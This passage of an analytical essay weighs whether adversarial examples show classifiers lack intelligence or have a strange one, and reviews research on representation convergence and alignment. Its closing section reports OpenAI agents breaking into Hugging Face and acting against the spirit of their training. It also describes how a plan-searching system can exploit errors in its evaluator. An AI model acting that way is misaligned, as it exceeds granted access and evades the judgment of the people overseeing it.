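Step 1 is false as it stands. In a well-known 1981 experiment, researchers asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", failing to use their knowledge that the ark was Noah's.

A defender of the argument could say instead that people who have a concept apply it correctly once they look again. Most people who fall for the question about Moses see their mistake as soon as someone repeats the name. An ordinary image classifier has no second look, because it passes the picture through its layers only once.

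A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes such a network as raw perception without a "reflective error correction loop". If that is right, we should compare the network's answer with a person's first impression, which adversarial changes also sway, though much less. We can't tell from the altered panda image whether the network lacks the concept of a panda or only lacks a second stage that would catch the mistake.

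Step 2 depends on who is looking. Suppose a blind man recognises his sister by her voice, and a skilled mimic fools him. The case would be plain to any sighted bystander, but the man still has the concept of his sister. He also knows that she is more than a voice, so he would change his mind if someone told him about the mimic. GoogLeNet has no other knowledge of pandas that could correct the error caused by the misleading pattern. This is a better reason than the mistake itself for saying that it understands little about pandas.

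Step 3 is true of the label, because people decided what "gibbon" means. It is harder to say what the network's internal state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects such questions with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state whenever the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. If the state means "horse", the cow causes an error, but if it means "horse or cow in the dark", there is no error. A complete record of when the state occurs would fit both readings. Likewise, the state that produces the label "gibbon" occurs both with gibbons and with pictures that contain a particular faint pattern.

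The argument is stronger if it starts from the whole pattern of errors. An attacker could turn practically every correct answer from the standard CIFAR-10 network into a wrong one, which is good evidence that the network has a narrow grasp of the categories. But a child who calls every four-legged animal a dog also has a narrow grasp, and we would say the child has learned part of the concept. If step 4 claims only that the network's grasp is partial, step 5 no longer leads to the conclusion that the network has no intelligence.

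*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the deficit view for newer systems. It reports that language models can correctly answer "keystone questions", which people can normally answer only if they understand a concept, without understanding the concept. A short test works for people because someone who can explain what a sonnet is can usually recognise one. If a model can explain sonnets without being able to recognise them, a test designed for people will overestimate its understanding.

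This version assumes only that abilities go together differently in a model than in a person, which supporters of the alien view also claim. It doesn't assume that a system with understanding would make no mistakes.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against ranking every mind on a single scale. Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, for example, describe machines climbing from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. On the strictest version of such a scale, tasks are like the heights of a high-jump bar, and anyone who fails at one metre will fail at two. A machine that made a mistake no child would make would then rank below a child at everything. That can't be right for current systems, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 but can still miscount steaming mugs.

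A looser scale would average a system's scores on many tasks, but someone has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose an AI system scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on everyday vision, while a person scores 40 and 95. With equal weights, the person leads 67.5 to 60. If mathematics counts double, the system leads 70 to about 58. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice of weights is arbitrary, because there are countless possible goals and environments and no correct way to list them. They also don't accept IQ tests as a shortcut, because a high score may go with other abilities in people but need not in a language model.

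They therefore treat intelligence, the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, as having a great many dimensions. An intelligence is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. People's range is limited too, since we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or carry out many plans on the sea floor.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do in tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if the same mechanisms produce that behaviour in both. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard AI as the strangest yet, because it has a different physical basis, no evolutionary history and goals that its makers gave it.

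They then apply this to the classifiers. Insects and birds evolved flight separately, and their different wings suit different conditions. Likewise, a network that sorts photographs by a different method from people's should succeed on most of the pictures people find easy and fail on some. Calling a strawberry a toy poodle shows a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, but a blind spot is not evidence against intelligence in general.

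Nautilus reported a similar view in 2015. When someone sees a face in toast, other people understand the mistake because they have the same visual system. The researcher Solon Barocas told the magazine that networks also see things that aren't there, but not the things we would see. The difference is one of degree, though, since people in later experiments could often guess which label a network had given a meaningless picture.

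### What the alien view has to answer

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence so broadly that even a thermostat has a little, because it uses a temperature reading to keep a room warm. A critic could object that they win the argument by choosing a definition that almost every working machine meets. They accept that very simple systems qualify in some environments, and reply that intelligence is a matter of degree. AI researchers used similar definitions long before this dispute, so this one wasn't contrived to win it. But with a definition this broad, we learn very little from calling a classifier intelligent, and we still don't have an answer to Marcus's question of whether a program understood walls.

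Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of intelligence gives adversarial examples more weight than they suggest. A system that reads road signs must work in environments that include streets where someone has put stickers on the stop signs. If it fails there, it is by their definition less intelligent than an otherwise equal system that can read stop signs with or without stickers.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that fooled classifiers are "responding reasonably, but using an alien reasoning process" is also questionable. They base it on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, whose experiments show that networks use patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict an image's category. We don't think of a barometer as reasoning, even though it also responds consistently to something people can't see and its readings help to predict rain.

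The best reply is that much of human intelligence isn't reasoning either. People recognize objects in a cluttered room without reasoning about them, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel count this as intelligence. They could drop the word "reasoning" and say that a classifier does part of what the human visual system does, using different features. But this wouldn't cover Nakkiran's adversarial bugs, which exploited accidents of one network's training. A network fooled by them wasn't responding to anything useful. Even a useful pattern may be an artefact of the photographs rather than a property of the objects.

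The most serious difficulty with the alien view is that it might explain any result, because successes can be taken as signs of intelligence and absurd failures as signs of strange intelligence. However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject conclusions drawn from a single task or a small range of tasks, so failure across a wide range would still count against a system's intelligence. They also predict that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, which would prove false if such failures stopped.

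The failures have continued so far, as Google's exam of easy questions shows, but both the deficit view and the alien-intelligence view predict this, so it doesn't favour either. The views differ more clearly over when systems should succeed. A system that has only learned responses to particular situations should break down when the situation changes, while one with a broad but strange intelligence should cope with most changes and have scattered gaps. The Breakout programs fit the first description, but the model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis fits the second much better, so the answer may differ between neural networks.

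Some outward differences between AI systems and people have already shrunk. Commenters on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discuss a very large vision transformer that preferred shape to texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. One of them suspected that engineers had deliberately corrected a known difference, and that the model's size alone did not explain the change. How strange a network looks depends partly on what its makers try to fix.

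### Four things that "alien" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "alien". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alien abilities, goals, ideas and concepts. The last column of the table adds what adversarial examples can show about each.

| What is alien | Example | Could people understand it? | Evidence from adversarial examples |
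|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | A system far better than people at some tasks and worse at others | Yes | They reveal weaknesses that people don't share |
| Goals | Aims that differ from those its makers intended | Yes, they could describe the aims | None directly, since a classifier only assigns labels |
| Ideas | A sound scientific hypothesis that no research group was likely to think of | Yes, once someone states it | None directly |
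| Concepts | An internal distinction for which people have no adequate concept | No | Non-robust features are possible cases |

Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the first sense with *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He writes that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable" to human intelligence, and that a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability. But the essay is also about goals. Pachocki warns that we can't assume such a system follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would.

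Pierucci and colleagues are most interested in alien concepts. Part of their case is a counting argument, which a small example can illustrate. Ten on-off units have 1,024 possible states. Each set of those states is a property the units could have, so there are 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308. With 26 letters and a space, only about 10^143 texts of 100 characters are possible, so nearly all the properties have no description of that length.

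The same is true of ten light switches, so the argument shows nothing special about AI. Pierucci and colleagues use an idealised version with infinitely many states, and they accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any property that people can't describe. They argue that such experiments are possible because researchers can find an internal pattern, alter it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour without knowing what the pattern represents.

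Experiments on adversarial examples show that networks use patterns people don't perceive, but not that people are unable to conceive of them. Researchers can reverse these patterns, called non-robust features, and watch the label change, though they can't name most of them. People can grasp a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can easily learn the distinction. People can also understand patterns they can't see, such as certain pixels being brighter by 0.01 in pictures of cats.

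One possible test is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language and then try to rebuild the activity from the words. Pierucci and colleagues describe a tool that does this. Whatever the tool can't rebuild might lie outside human concepts, or the tool might just translate poorly.

### Whether networks are converging on one picture of the world

If AI systems all came to organise the world the way people do, their inner workings would be less strange than Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns from either should learn something about the world that produced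 them.

To test this, the researchers used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, each of which turns an item into a long list of numbers. For each item, they found the k other items with the most similar numbers in each system. The score is

(number of neighbours the two systems have in common) / k,

averaged over all the items. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. With the 10 neighbours and 1,024 items that they used, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement or major differences.

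They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world in which every event leaves exactly one picture and one sentence. A network that learns which things occur together can end up measuring the similarity of a and b, apart from a constant, as

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ].

If rain occurs in 5% of scenes, umbrellas in 2%, and both in 1%, then rain and umbrellas occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 10, or about 2.3. The figure is the same whether the network learns from pictures or sentences. But real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and no picture fully expresses a belief in free speech. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, agreement between the two kinds of network rose.

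Later work has weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures of similarity rise when networks get larger, even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more chance agreement, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers therefore shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and found the score t that only about 5% of the shuffled sets exceeded. They then corrected the real score s:

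corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After the correction, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole layout of the items, but stayed near 0.85 for one based on shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about how far apart they are. They see this as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it.

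Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may be only roughly similar to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. When the researchers searched among 15 million items, the agreement score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the vision network might find cars in the same pose, while the language model might find captions about the same make. Agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection.

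Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They describe overlapping "Umwelten", the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the separate worlds that animals perceive. Members of the two teams also disagree about what is worth explaining. Alexei Efros, who worked on the later study, thinks the differences between models are more informative. Phillip Isola, who worked on the original one, told Quanta Magazine that science should look for "the universals" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

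The evidence somewhat supports the overlap view for broad categories. It can't rule out the alien view, because networks could become more like one another without becoming more like people. Adversarial examples that transfer between networks, for instance, exploit weaknesses that networks share and people mostly don't. The measurements also used ordinary pictures and captions, so they don't show how the systems would arrange altered ones. Huh and colleagues add that engineers often try to make AI human-like. Networks might therefore converge because of their makers' preferences, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

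### What strangeness means for moral standing

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two competing lessons about whether AI systems deserve moral concern. One is that if intelligence matters morally in itself, a system could deserve concern even though its abilities are unlike ours. Absurd mistakes would then be a poor reason to dismiss it.

Intelligence may matter only because it usually goes with something else, such as the ability to feel or membership of a moral community. We know this link from people and other animals, and it might not hold in a strange intelligence, so a system could be brilliant and feel nothing. Adversarial examples can't settle whether a system feels anything, because they are evidence only about which inputs change its answers.

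### Adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. After more than a decade of trying, researchers still can't make networks classify pictures as people do, because there are far too many possible pictures to check. Good behaviour also has to hold over an enormous range of inputs, so Salvatore and colleagues warn that alignment may be even harder. They expect a similar problem in language, where many strings of gibberish could probably lead a model to assign high probability to any given next word.

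*Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains why rare errors could matter so much. Suppose an AI system searches for plans and uses a learned model to rate them. One plan in 10 million is excellent, and the model gives it the top rating. The model also gives the top rating to one bad plan in every million. Random checks would probably miss these errors. Yet among 10 million plans, ten bad ones and one excellent one would get the top rating, so a system that chose among them at random would choose a bad plan ten times out of eleven. The search finds the model's errors as an attacker would, although nobody intends to fool the model.

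The 2024 essay recalls a 2018 disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient-based training to leave "weird squiggles", odd errors that a powerful search could find, and thought that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably make networks robust to altered pictures, given enough capacity and data. The essay leans cautiously towards Christiano, because changes to pictures designed to fool robust networks also changed what people saw.

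Later evidence doesn't settle the question. Attacks still fool even the leading CIFAR-10 network on many photographs, though some also changed what people saw.

Even complete success with pictures might not carry over to alignment. A commenter on the essay points out that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may change and a correct label for every altered input. With photographs, researchers limit the change and reuse the original label. A system that searches for ways to change the world has no such limit, and people may not know whether an unfamiliar outcome is good. Asking them to judge each outcome would be slow, and adversarial examples might fool them too.

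A classifier's errors are about what is in a picture, but a system could also understand exactly what people want and still not act on it. Pachocki gives an example in which values carried over only partly to a new situation. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people, according to Pachocki, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Testing whether the agents could recognise forbidden actions would not have been enough to predict this.
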